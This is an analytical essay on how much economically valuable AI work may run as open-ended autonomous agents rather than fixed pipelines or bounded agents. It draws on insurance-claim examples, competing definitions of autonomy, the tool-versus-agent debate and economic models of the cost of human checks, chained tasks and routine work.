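# How much economically valuable AI work will run as open-ended autonomous agents

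## Pipelines, agents and the units in which they are counted

Companies use AI language models, which are programs that read and write text, for jobs such as answering customers, checking documents and writing software. In some systems, programmers fix the order of the steps and the model carries out each one. In others, called AI agents, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and can use tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. Some agents pursue a broad goal for hours without anyone approving their actions. How much economically valuable AI work will run this way is an open question, and people who try to answer it often count different things.

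The answer matters for forecasting how AI will affect firms and jobs. An insurer can add a model to a claims process it already understands and save a few minutes on each claim without changing the process. If it instead hands the running of its claims department to an agent, the role of its staff changes, and it has to decide who is responsible for the results.

It matters for safety because the two insurers need different kinds of supervision. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that systems which only execute predefined workflows may need little oversight, while systems that act independently may need stricter testing and monitoring. Agents also leave people less chance to step in before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.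 A regulator can look for open-ended agents one by one if they do two per cent of the work, but not if they do half of it.

### One insurance claim, run three ways

The basic distinction between pipelines and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if code written beforehand calls the models and their tools in order, and an agent if the model directs its own process. A fixed pipeline is a workflow in this sense. It may branch, sending refund requests down one path and technical questions down another, but it is still a pipeline because people set every branch in advance.

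Agents can be bounded or open-ended. A bounded agent chooses its own steps, but its task, tools and end point are fixed. An open-ended agent pursues a broad goal, choosing its own subgoals and steps and working for long stretches without human approval.

Since July 2025, the German insurer Allianz has used a system called Project Nemo to handle small claims in Australia for food spoiled when storms cut the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the software checks that the policy covers spoiled food, looks for a storm that matches the claim, screens for fraud, works out a payment and writes a summary, all in under five minutes. A claims handler then makes the payment decision. Allianz describes seven "agents", one for each role, but the roles stay the same from claim to claim and so, on Allianz's description, does their order. That makes Nemo a fixed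 pipeline with a human check at the end. If its planner component could skip or reorder the checks, Nemo would be closer to a bounded agent.

A bounded agent would receive the same claim with an instruction to settle it, access to the policy file and weather records, a way to write to the claimant and a payment limit of A$500. It might pay this claim based on a photograph and an outage notice. On the next claim, it might ask for a receipt, notice that the address differs from the one on the policy and look up earlier claims. The agent chooses these steps as it works, but a person has set the task to start with a claim and end with a decision on it.

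An open-ended agent would receive a goal such as "bring down the cost and delay of storm claims this season". It might conclude that small food claims take up too much of the handlers' time, rewrite the checks, clear the backlog, and then turn to the prices that repair firms charge. Processing the A$250 claim would be one step in a plan that the system made itself.

Real systems mix these forms. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the model works on its own within each step. Sixteen of the 20 systems in the paper's case studies follow preset steps. The sensible rule is to classify a whole piece of work by who orders its main steps, so the insurance system is a fixed pipeline with small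 bounded agents inside it. Anthropic uses the term "workflow" for an arrangement in which a central model splits a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Under this rule, it is better to count that arrangement as a bounded agent, because the central model picks the subtasks.

A long and intricate pipeline is still not an agent if the model is only following a written procedure. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), the procedure for an insurance claim has 55 nodes, covering everything from verifying coverage to authorising a rental car and closing the file.

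### Four properties under one word

Much of the confusion about agents comes from the word "autonomy", which covers at least four separate properties: who sets the steps, who sets the goal, how long the system runs without a human check, and what it can change in the world.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, show that an application can be highly autonomous in one respect and not in another. They read the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agent systems, and graded each on several attributes. These included whether the order of steps was preset, flexible within limits, or unbounded, and how often the software consults its user. Composio has a preset order but never consults its user, and it can run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the machine it runs on. GPT-Academic has no set limit on how its agents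 interact, yet it always consults the user. If each application were given a single autonomy score, which of these two ranked higher would depend entirely on which attribute the scorer cared about. Ten applications are too few to show how common such mismatches are. The three raters also agreed much less about what actions each application could take than about its step order, so what an agent can do is hard to judge from code alone.

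Official definitions of autonomy are based on different properties. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which bidt's *autonomous systems* quotes, reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended field of use without outside control. By that definition, a bounded agent is not autonomous, however many steps it chooses. The European Union's machinery rules count a mobile machine as autonomous if it can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement, so a warehouse vehicle on a fixed route could qualify.

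In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They describe five roles that a developer can give the user, from an operator who directs the work throughout to an observer who only watches. By this definition, even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action. They distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do, giving the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, and so is highly autonomous, but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

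Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank systems by power on a separate scale, from those that only reason over text they are given, through those that can look things up or write drafts, to those that make final submissions and payments. They add that the designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A handler who must approve every payment will catch some bad ones, but this doesn't recover the money from those the handler misses.

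The three-way classification is based on steps, goals and, for open-ended agents, how long they run unsupervised. It does not account for how much a system can affect the world. An open-ended agent may have permission only to read and report, while a pipeline may move money.

### No person in the loop, and no agent either

Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany has a pipeline of this kind. Customers upload an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models validate fields such as the date and policy number and compare them with the policy data. Uncertain cases go to a human expert. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the system processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, and Allianz paid simple claims within hours. No person took part in the fully automated claims between upload and payment. The pipeline still did not use an agent, because people had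 set the goal and the steps, and the models only had to read invoices correctly.

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes who carries out each activity in a process from who decides the order of the activities. A person, a set of rules or an AI agent can fill either role. A detective who hands digital evidence to an AI agent for analysis still runs the investigation. In the pet-claims pipeline, rules determine the order of the steps and models do the reading. The paper calls a process automated when people have defined all its possible decisions beforehand, and autonomous when agents manage it themselves.

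When something unforeseen happens, an automated process with no rule for it may have to stop or wait for a person, whereas an agent tries something. Figures on how often humans take part are therefore a poor substitute for figures on agents. Such a measure would class half of those German pet claims as autonomous but exclude a bounded agent whose every decision goes to a handler.

### How the unit decides the answer

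Even with the definitions settled, the agents' share of AI work depends on the unit used to count it. One common unit is the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Models read and write in tokens, and suppliers measure and price usage by the token. Most firms reach a model through an API, the interface that lets their own software call the model, so the supplier has a record of the tokens they use.

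Suppose a firm has nine pipelines and one agent. The pipelines together handle 90,000 short cases a month, each using 1,000 tokens and saving an employee 3 minutes. The agent handles 300 jobs a month, each using 2 million tokens and saving 5 hours.

| Unit | Nine pipelines | One agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Cases or jobs a month | 90,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
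| Tokens a month | 90 million | 600 million | 87% |
| Hours saved a month | 4,500 | 1,500 | 25% |

Agents handle very few of this firm's cases but use nearly all of its tokens, so their share of the work depends on which unit you count. The numbers are invented, but the lopsided token use is realistic. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat does, mostly because of the text they read. At the toy firm, the agent uses 400,000 tokens per hour saved, and the pipelines use 20,000 per hour saved.

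Hours saved come closest to economic value but are the hardest to measure, and the agent's 25% share of them depends heavily on the assumptions. If an employee must spend two hours reviewing each of the agent's jobs, its share of the net hours saved falls to about 17%. If the agent saves the time of specialists who earn three times as much as the clerks, its share of the wages saved rises to half. If each of the 300 jobs has a set end point, the agent is bounded, and the firm's share of open-ended work is zero in every row of the table.

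Counts of deployments are also ambiguous, because Nemo could be recorded as one system or as seven agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead counts tool calls, which are single requests by a model to run code, search a database or take some other action. Anthropic notes that a sample of tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row. Token counts are biased in the same direction. Anthropic also has no reliable way to join separate API requests into one session, and it cannot see whether someone at the customer reviews the output afterwards.

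Labour economists start from jobs instead. Their usual source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and task ratings. They use it to calculate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or has been observed doing, under a stated test. If a claims adjuster has 20 listed tasks and a model could do 12 of them, the occupation's exposure is 60%. This figure doesn't distinguish between pipelines and agents. Unless the researcher adds weights, a task that fills most of the week also counts the same as one that comes up twice a year.

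### What needs an agent, what could use one, what will

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: what work needs open-ended agents, what work such agents could do, and what work firms will give them.

Whether a task needs an agent depends on the work itself. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write the path into code. A disputed fire insurance claim may well fit, since each answer from the claimant or the fire brigade changes what to ask next. But it needs only a bounded agent, because the aim doesn't change. Work needs an open-ended agent only if it also has subgoals that nobody could have listed at the start, which is a much stricter condition.

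How much work could run as open-ended autonomous agents depends on the models' capabilities, and changes with every release. Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean what an agent could do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task it can finish from end to end with acceptable reliability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of competing definitions, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A rising score on such a test shows that firms could delegate more work, but not whether they have.

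How much work firms give to open-ended agents also depends on permission, cost and who is blamed for mistakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats an agent's assessed capability as one factor in how much autonomy an organisation allows it, but not the only one. There is some evidence that users allow agents less autonomy than they can handle. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic infers that users were holding its models back, because the growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. That inference seems fair for software, where automated tests catch many mistakes, but an insurer with no such tests may have good reason to allow less autonomy.

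The gap can also run the other way. A firm may give an agent work that doesn't need one, because writing a single instruction takes less effort than designing a pipeline. This raises agents' share of tokens even where a pipeline would have saved the same hours.

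## Theory: when it pays to let AI choose the steps

Writers on AI safety debated whether firms would want AI agents years before anyone could buy one. The debate grew out of a proposal to make advanced AI safe by having software give advice and leaving all actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such software "tool AI" in 2011 and later used Google Maps as the example. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. If tools could do everything that agents can, firms would have no commercial reason to build agents. Economists have since studied a narrower version of the question by calculating what a firm saves when a person stops checking each step.

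### Services or agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools would lose to agents, partly because agents are faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the person has no such limit. Gwern also points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

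The other reason is that agents can be more capable, because a system that can act can also choose which data to collect, what to look up and how long to work on a problem. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. As Gwern acknowledges, the proof requires the agent to have learned when not to act. It also leaves out cost. An insurer that lets an agent reorder its fraud checks has to test many more sequences of checks than before, and gains nothing on claims where the old order was already right.

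In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the services customers buy, such as translation or engineering design. Each service performs a limited task with limited resources. A large enough collection of them, including one that develops new services, would cover whatever work a general agent could do. One chapter is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities). In another, Drexler argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor from outside without approving every step or slowing the work.

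Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, because they define their terms differently. Gwern's "tools" take no action without a person, while Drexler's "services" may act alone if their tasks have limits. The Allianz pipeline that pays German pet claims automatically is therefore a service but not a tool. A bounded agent that settles claims of up to A$500 by itself would fit both forecasts. They do disagree about open-ended agents, which Drexler thinks firms can do without.

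Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that AI services can safely compete with a unified agent. He argues that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, and that weak services are hard to combine into something competitive. Many complex tasks don't split neatly. While writing his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how a service that understands ideas would pass that impression to a service that writes essays. If many services need the same mental abilities, it would also be cheaper to build those once, in a single system.

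Ngo expects AI to take over the human roles too. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep one. It may then merge its narrow systems into one and give that system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo does agree with Drexler that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI.

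Language models have since settled part of this. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. After GPT-4 came out, he reviewed his report and conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than a set of task-focused ones, and noted that instructions and further training can fit a general model to a narrow role. Ngo was right that the faculties would end up in one system. But a firm can use the same model in nine pipelines and one agent, so a general model doesn't by itself mean that AI will do general jobs.

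Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how strong the incentives are to build capable systems that also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means understanding the world well enough to see what gaining or losing power would bring about. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need either, but creating and selling a profitable product seems to need planning, especially in a new situation with little room for trial and error. Carlsmith is cautious about such judgements because people have often wrongly inferred that an AI must do a task the way humans do it.

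Carlsmith defines incentives broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, then people who want cheap tables create an incentive to make flammable ones, even if they would be just as happy with tables that don't burn. By this definition, the ease of setting up an agent counts as an incentive to use one. Of the reasons he considers, Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that other systems could do the same work.

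Carlsmith also describes how a company might automate its chief executive's planning by combining systems that don't plan on their own. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though no single system does. This makes Drexler's forecast less reassuring, because even if services prevail, open-ended agents built from them could still run companies. A person could take over one of the roles, such as judging legality. Carlsmith regards that as a useful check, but expects pressure to remove it as people increasingly hold the system back.

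The four authors predict different patterns of deployment. If Drexler is right, open-ended agents will do a small share of the work even after models can do more. Gwern expects firms to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, and this preference should appear first where delays do the most harm. Ngo predicts that services will come first and later merge, while Carlsmith predicts a mixture in which planning systems do the novel work. An increase in AI actions taken without human approval would be consistent with all four predictions. A better test is whether firms that could use a capable open-ended agent still set the goal and limits of each task themselves.

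### What a check costs

None of these authors says how much time a human check takes or when a firm should drop it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) supply a formula in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand in a known time, or have AI do it and spend time *t* on each attempt, instructing the AI and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the worker repeats the process until one does. That takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so a single AI step takes an average of *t*/*q* of the worker's time.

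The firm can also give the AI several steps in a row, which the paper calls an AI chain. The worker checks only the output of the last step, so one attempt at the chain takes no more of the worker's time than one attempt at that step alone. But the attempt fails if any step fails. If failures are independent of one another, the expected cost is

*t* (last step) / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

A small insurance claim might have three steps: confirm the cover, match the claim to the storm and work out the payment. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time, each check takes 10 minutes, and failed work is redone and checked again. Checking each step separately takes an average of 10/0.9, or 11.1 minutes per step, which adds up to 33.3 minutes per claim. If the AI does all three steps before a single check, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so checking takes an average of 10/0.729,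 or 13.7 minutes per claim.

| AI success rate at each step | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 min | 80.0 min |
| 58% | 51.7 min | 51.3 min |
| 90% | 33.3 min | 13.7 min |
| 99% | 30.3 min | 10.3 min |

With an unreliable AI, the worker wastes more time on failed chains than separate checks would take. The chain saves time when 10/*q*³ is less than 30/*q*, that is, when *q* is above about 58%.

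The same formula gives the best number of steps between checks in a long process. If all the steps are alike, extending a chain from *k* steps to *k* + 1 lowers the cost per step whenever *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). At 90% success the firm should check after every nine or ten steps, and at 99% after every 99 or 100. Cutting the failure rate tenfold makes the best unchecked stretch about ten times as long. On this reasoning, firms will remove human checks as models improve, even if attitudes to AI stay the same.

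Now suppose that a person can do the middle step by hand in 8 minutes, compared with 11.1 minutes for AI with a check. Giving the person that step increases the total time for the claim from 13.7 minutes for the chain to 11.1 + 8 + 11.1 = 30.2 minutes, because it cuts the chain in two and each part needs its own check. Even if the person could do the step instantly, checking would take 22.2 minutes. With the 8-minute manual step, bringing in the person would save time only if the AI's success rate on that step fell below about 41%.

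In one example from the paper, the AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person does that step in less time. Yet having the AI do all three steps as a chain takes 15.6 units of time, against 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it better in isolation. Demirer and colleagues prove that, with suitable neighbouring steps, AI can take over a step no matter how much better the person is at it.

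The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a process has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm's cheapest option is to use no AI, which costs 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the cost falls to 24.2. An exposure score would be 50% in both cases.

Adoption can also jump even when AI improves gradually. Demirer and colleagues give an example of a process with one easy and one hard step, where AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives it only the easy step up to about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. Extrapolating from the long middle range would miss the switch to chaining.

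In the model, people set the sequence of steps in advance, so a chain is a fixed pipeline with the human checks in the middle removed. A firm that can write its steps down can therefore get the saving without an agent. It may do better with a pipeline, because programmers can put automatic tests between the steps. If a free and perfect test caught each failure and the pipeline repeated the step before moving on, the worker in the example would spend only 10 minutes on the claim. An agent has an advantage when nobody can write the sequence in advance, and Ngo and Carlsmith think this is true of much valuable work. The arithmetic of long runs still applies there, because an agent that makes 50 decisions without review has to get nearly all of them right.

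### Do real jobs show chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two datasets. The first was O*NET's lists of tasks. They used records of conversations with Claude to mark the tasks that AI carries out, and asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order, because O*NET gives none. The second was a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. The catalogue has no data on AI use, so the researchers gave each step the label of the most similar O*NET task, where they could find one. This left only 4% of the steps marked as AI work, compared with 13% in O*NET.

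Tasks that AI carries out tend to sit next to each other. The average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long in O*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue, both longer than chance would produce (based on 1,000 random rearrangements). Even at an average of 1.45, more than half of the runs consist of a single task. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or just after. That gap fell to 4 to 6 points after adjusting for the type of occupation or activity, and tasks two places away then made no clear difference.

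The results on scattered steps were mixed. In the catalogue, processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of their steps, even with the share of suitable steps held constant. In O*NET, the researchers found no clear effect. They suggest that the effect appears only where the order of the steps is known rather than guessed. That is plausible, but the catalogue covers a narrower range of work and its labels are second-hand.

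Demirer and colleagues present these findings as associations, not proof of cause. The conversation records don't show whether anyone checked each output, and the researchers count a task as AI work whether the person delegated it or worked on it with the model. Neighbouring tasks often use the same documents and software, so a worker who checked every result could produce the same clusters. The tests support the idea that AI use spreads to adjacent tasks, but they give much weaker support to the idea that it does so because firms are saving on checks.

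### When the check misses failures

The cost formula assumes that the worker repeats a chain "until it succeeds", which implies that the worker recognises every failure. That is demanding for long chains. At 90% success per step, a ten-step chain succeeds only 35% of the time, so the worker has to recognise and reject 65% of its outputs.

Suppose instead that the worker misses some failures and passes them on as good work. The results below are for the three-step claim at 90% success per step.

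| Share of failures caught | Separate checks: time and faulty claims | One check: time and faulty claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.3 min, 0% | 13.7 min, 0% |
| 80% in every check | 32.6 min, 6.4% | 12.8 min, 6.9% |
| 80% in step checks, 50% in the final check | 32.6 min, 6.4% | 11.6 min, 15.7% |

If a final check catches mistakes as reliably as a check on each step, checking only at the end adds little risk for the short chain. The risk is greater when mistakes in early steps are hard to see in the final result. For example, a payment may be correct to the cent but based on the wrong storm. Longer chains make this problem worse. If the final check catches 80% of failures, 27% of the results accepted from the ten-step chain would be faulty.

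The time in the right-hand column falls as the checking gets worse, because a worker who misses a failure doesn't redo the work. A manager who tracked only minutes per claim would see a careless final check as an improvement.

Two arguments suggest that final checks will be weaker. In Demirer and colleagues' model, when the firm can redesign its jobs, the worker overseeing a chain of automated steps needs only the skill to check the last one. The firm can then hire a lower-paid checker, who may also be less able to spot an early mistake. Gwern argues that people check less as they come to trust a system, and lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow their satnav. In usage records from Anthropic's coding agent, experienced users do approve more actions automatically, though this may be because they have learned which actions are safe.

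If a more thorough final check took the full 30 minutes to review all three steps, the chain would take 41.2 minutes, longer than with separate checks. It saves time as long as the final check takes less than about 24 minutes. Demirer and colleagues recognise this added checking time, and note that a chain still saves time if each extra step adds less to the final check than it would take on its own. They also treat each attempt by the AI as free, as it would be under a flat subscription. The ten-step chain needs almost three attempts on average, so a firm that pays by the token would save less than the formula suggests, and the measured costs of pipelines and agents matter.

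Whether to accept the weaker check depends on how much damage a faulty claim does. In the last row of the table, the chain saves 21 minutes per claim and produces 9.3 more faulty claims per hundred. It is worth using if the damage from a faulty claim is equivalent to less than about 226 minutes of the worker's time, or just under four hours. A mistake on a spoiled-food claim could fall below that limit, but wrongly refusing a claim for a burnt-down house would do far more damage.

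### Jobs in which one weak step spoils the output

In the chain model, the firm saves the time that AI frees up. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), instead assume that workers spend that time on their remaining tasks. The title refers to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task ruins the whole product.

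In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. A machine can take over any task at a fixed quality. When it does, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each better.

Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker does each at quality 1, so that output is also 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 0.6. If it takes over one task, the worker's quality on the other three rises to 1.33 and output becomes 0.6 × 1.33³, or 1.42. Output is 1.44 with two tasks automated, 0.86 with three, and 0.13 with all four. The firm gets the most output by automating half the job, even though the machine is worse than the worker at every task.

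This gives firms a reason, absent from the chain model, to keep people. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend that time on difficult diagnoses. In the four-task job, once the machine does three tasks, the worker spends all their hours on the fourth and does it at quality 4. A machine would have to do it at least that well to take over without lowering output.

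But wages give firms a reason to automate whole jobs. Imas imagines a system that costs $10 million and automates one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ them, but if it was their last task, the firm saves their whole salary. Firms therefore have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than jobs with many, such as management consulting. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be worthwhile. People could do the most important part of a process for years, then lose all their remaining tasks at once.

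Demirer and colleagues treat a manual step in the middle of a process as an interruption that adds a check, while for Gans and Goldfarb it can be the most valuable part of the job. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether extra attention improves the result. It probably does for a disputed fire claim, but an extra hour on a vet's invoice adds nothing if the software has already read the total correctly.

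### Who gains when AI works alone

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a whole economy rather than a single firm. People with less knowledge take on jobs and solve the ordinary problems, and people with more knowledge help them with the exceptions. A person can solve any problem whose difficulty is below their level of knowledge. AI turns computing power into any number of artificial workers, all with the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can both take on jobs and give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

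In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is higher with autonomous AI than with non-autonomous AI. This nearly follows from the set-up, because autonomous AI can do everything non-autonomous AI can and one more thing. They also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so firms never have to ration it between tasks in a way that holds people up.

The effects on incomes depend on how much autonomous AI knows. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the least knowledgeable people lose and the most knowledgeable gain. The AI competes with the least knowledgeable for their jobs, and it draws away the experts who used to help them, because the best experts now earn more by supporting AI. If the AI knows as much as an expert, the least knowledgeable gain too, because they can get cheap help with hard problems.

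Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most. It gives them advice without competing for their jobs, and the advice is cheaper because firms can't use the same computing power for autonomous work. Experts do less well, since AI competes with them as an adviser and can't do their routine work. Ide and Talamàs use this contrast to explain why some studies find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, while others find that it favours the highly skilled. It also means that a law restricting AI to an advisory role would reduce output but protect some people on low incomes.

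In this model, AI is "autonomous" if it can do a job from start to finish and pass the exceptions to a person. The German pet-claims pipeline already does that, though rules fix every step. The gain in output is therefore a reason to let AI complete work without a person, whether it runs as a pipeline, a bounded agent or an open-ended agent.

### Harm to others and pressure from competitors

None of these economic models includes a mistake that nobody notices. In the chain model, the worker catches every failure. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a problem that nobody can solve produces no output, so nobody mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. Gans and Goldfarb allow for poor quality, but assume the firm knows how good its machines are when it decides what to automate.

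The models also leave out harm to people outside the firm. In the example with the weak final check, a single check was the better choice if a faulty claim did less than about four hours' worth of damage. If the insurer bears only a quarter of the damage and its customers bear the rest, it will choose the single check until the damage reaches about 15 hours' worth. Compensation rules could make the insurer bear more of the damage. Legal duties of human oversight might keep the check in place, but a check that catches few failures adds time without preventing much harm.

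Competition makes this worse when customers can't see the quality of the work. An insurer with one weak check spends 11.6 minutes of staff time on each claim, while a rival with three good checks spends 32.6. The first insurer can charge less, and its customers may not learn that it mishandles claims until they make one. The careful insurer then has to give up its checks or lose business, even if the checks are worth more to customers than they cost. Ide and Talamàs include competition between firms, but their firms can't sell wrong answers, so none can undercut a rival that way.

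Firms may drop human checks even when they bear the losses themselves. A high-frequency trading firm can't involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, so when its software fails, losses mount faster than anyone can respond. Gwern cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software ran up large losses before its staff could work out what was wrong.

Drexler's answer would be to move people out of the process and have them monitor it. An insurer could let claims go through and review one in ten afterwards. At 10 minutes a review, that adds an average of one minute of work per claim without delaying any of them, and it would reveal recurring errors. But it wouldn't stop a wrong payment from going out. That is good enough for a spoiled food claim, where the insurer can pay the difference later, but it does little for a patient who has already gone without treatment because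 the software refused to approve it.

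## Task surveys: how much work is routine

A firm can build a fixed pipeline only if someone can write its steps down in advance. Labour economists have spent more than twenty years measuring a similar-sounding property. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and they estimate how much routine work each occupation involves. These estimates are a poor guide to which work will go to pipelines and which to agents, because economists designed the measures for ordinary computer programs, and a step in a pipeline can now be a call to a language model.

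### Rules that a programmer could write

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why demand for graduates rose as computers spread. They started from the fact that a computer follows stored instructions that specify what it does in every contingency. A task is routine, like adding up invoices, if programmers can write such instructions for it. A task is nonroutine, like reading a handwritten cheque, if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code, even though people follow them without trouble.

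They also separated manual tasks from those that involve handling information.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning, truck driving |

Autor and colleagues predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work.

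Their data came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. Government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists picked five of these ratings to represent different kinds of task. Mathematical reasoning represented analytic tasks, and responsibility for direction, control and planning represented interactive ones. How far a job requires meeting "set limits, tolerances, or standards" represented routine cognitive work. Finger dexterity represented routine manual work, and coordination of eye, hand and foot represented nonroutine manual work.

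None of these ratings measures whether a programmer could write rules for the task. Finger dexterity is a reasonable sign of routine work for someone who attaches hands to watch faces, but dentists also need it, and much of their work is not routine.

The ratings also have no natural unit, so Autor and colleagues converted them to ranks, with the average for 1960 set at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, as employment moved between occupations, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell from 53.1 to 44.4, and the average for nonroutine interactive tasks rose from 50.7 to 62.2. Among women, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell much further, from 58.2 to 41.6. These figures show the direction of change, but a score of 44.4 doesn't mean that 44.4% of work was routine.

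Industries that relied most on routine tasks in 1960 went on to use more computers. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 was, on average, about 19 points higher in the ranking of computer use by 1997. The relationship was clear, but the 1960 routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

### Categories built from O*NET, and an index

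Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, rebuilt the categories from O*NET's ratings.

| Category | O*NET items |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
| Nonroutine interpersonal | Maintaining personal relationships; guiding and motivating subordinates; coaching others |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks; importance of being exact or accurate; how structured the work is |
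| Routine manual | Pace set by equipment; controlling machines and processes; time spent making repetitive motions |
| Nonroutine manual | Operating vehicles or equipment; time spent handling objects, tools or controls; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

They put the items on a common scale, added them up within each category and rescaled the totals, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. They counted skill with the hands towards nonroutine work, although it had counted towards routine work in 2003. Deming (2015) used a different pair of O*NET questions, about how automated a job is and how important it is to repeat the same activities. The automation question partly measures what machines already do, so a job can score as more routine after a firm has automated some of it.

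Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, combined the ratings into a single routine task intensity index, which many later studies use:

index = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

"Abstract" covers analytic and interactive tasks, "manual" means nonroutine manual tasks, and ln is the natural logarithm. The scores come from the older *Dictionary* and are on a scale from 0 to 10.

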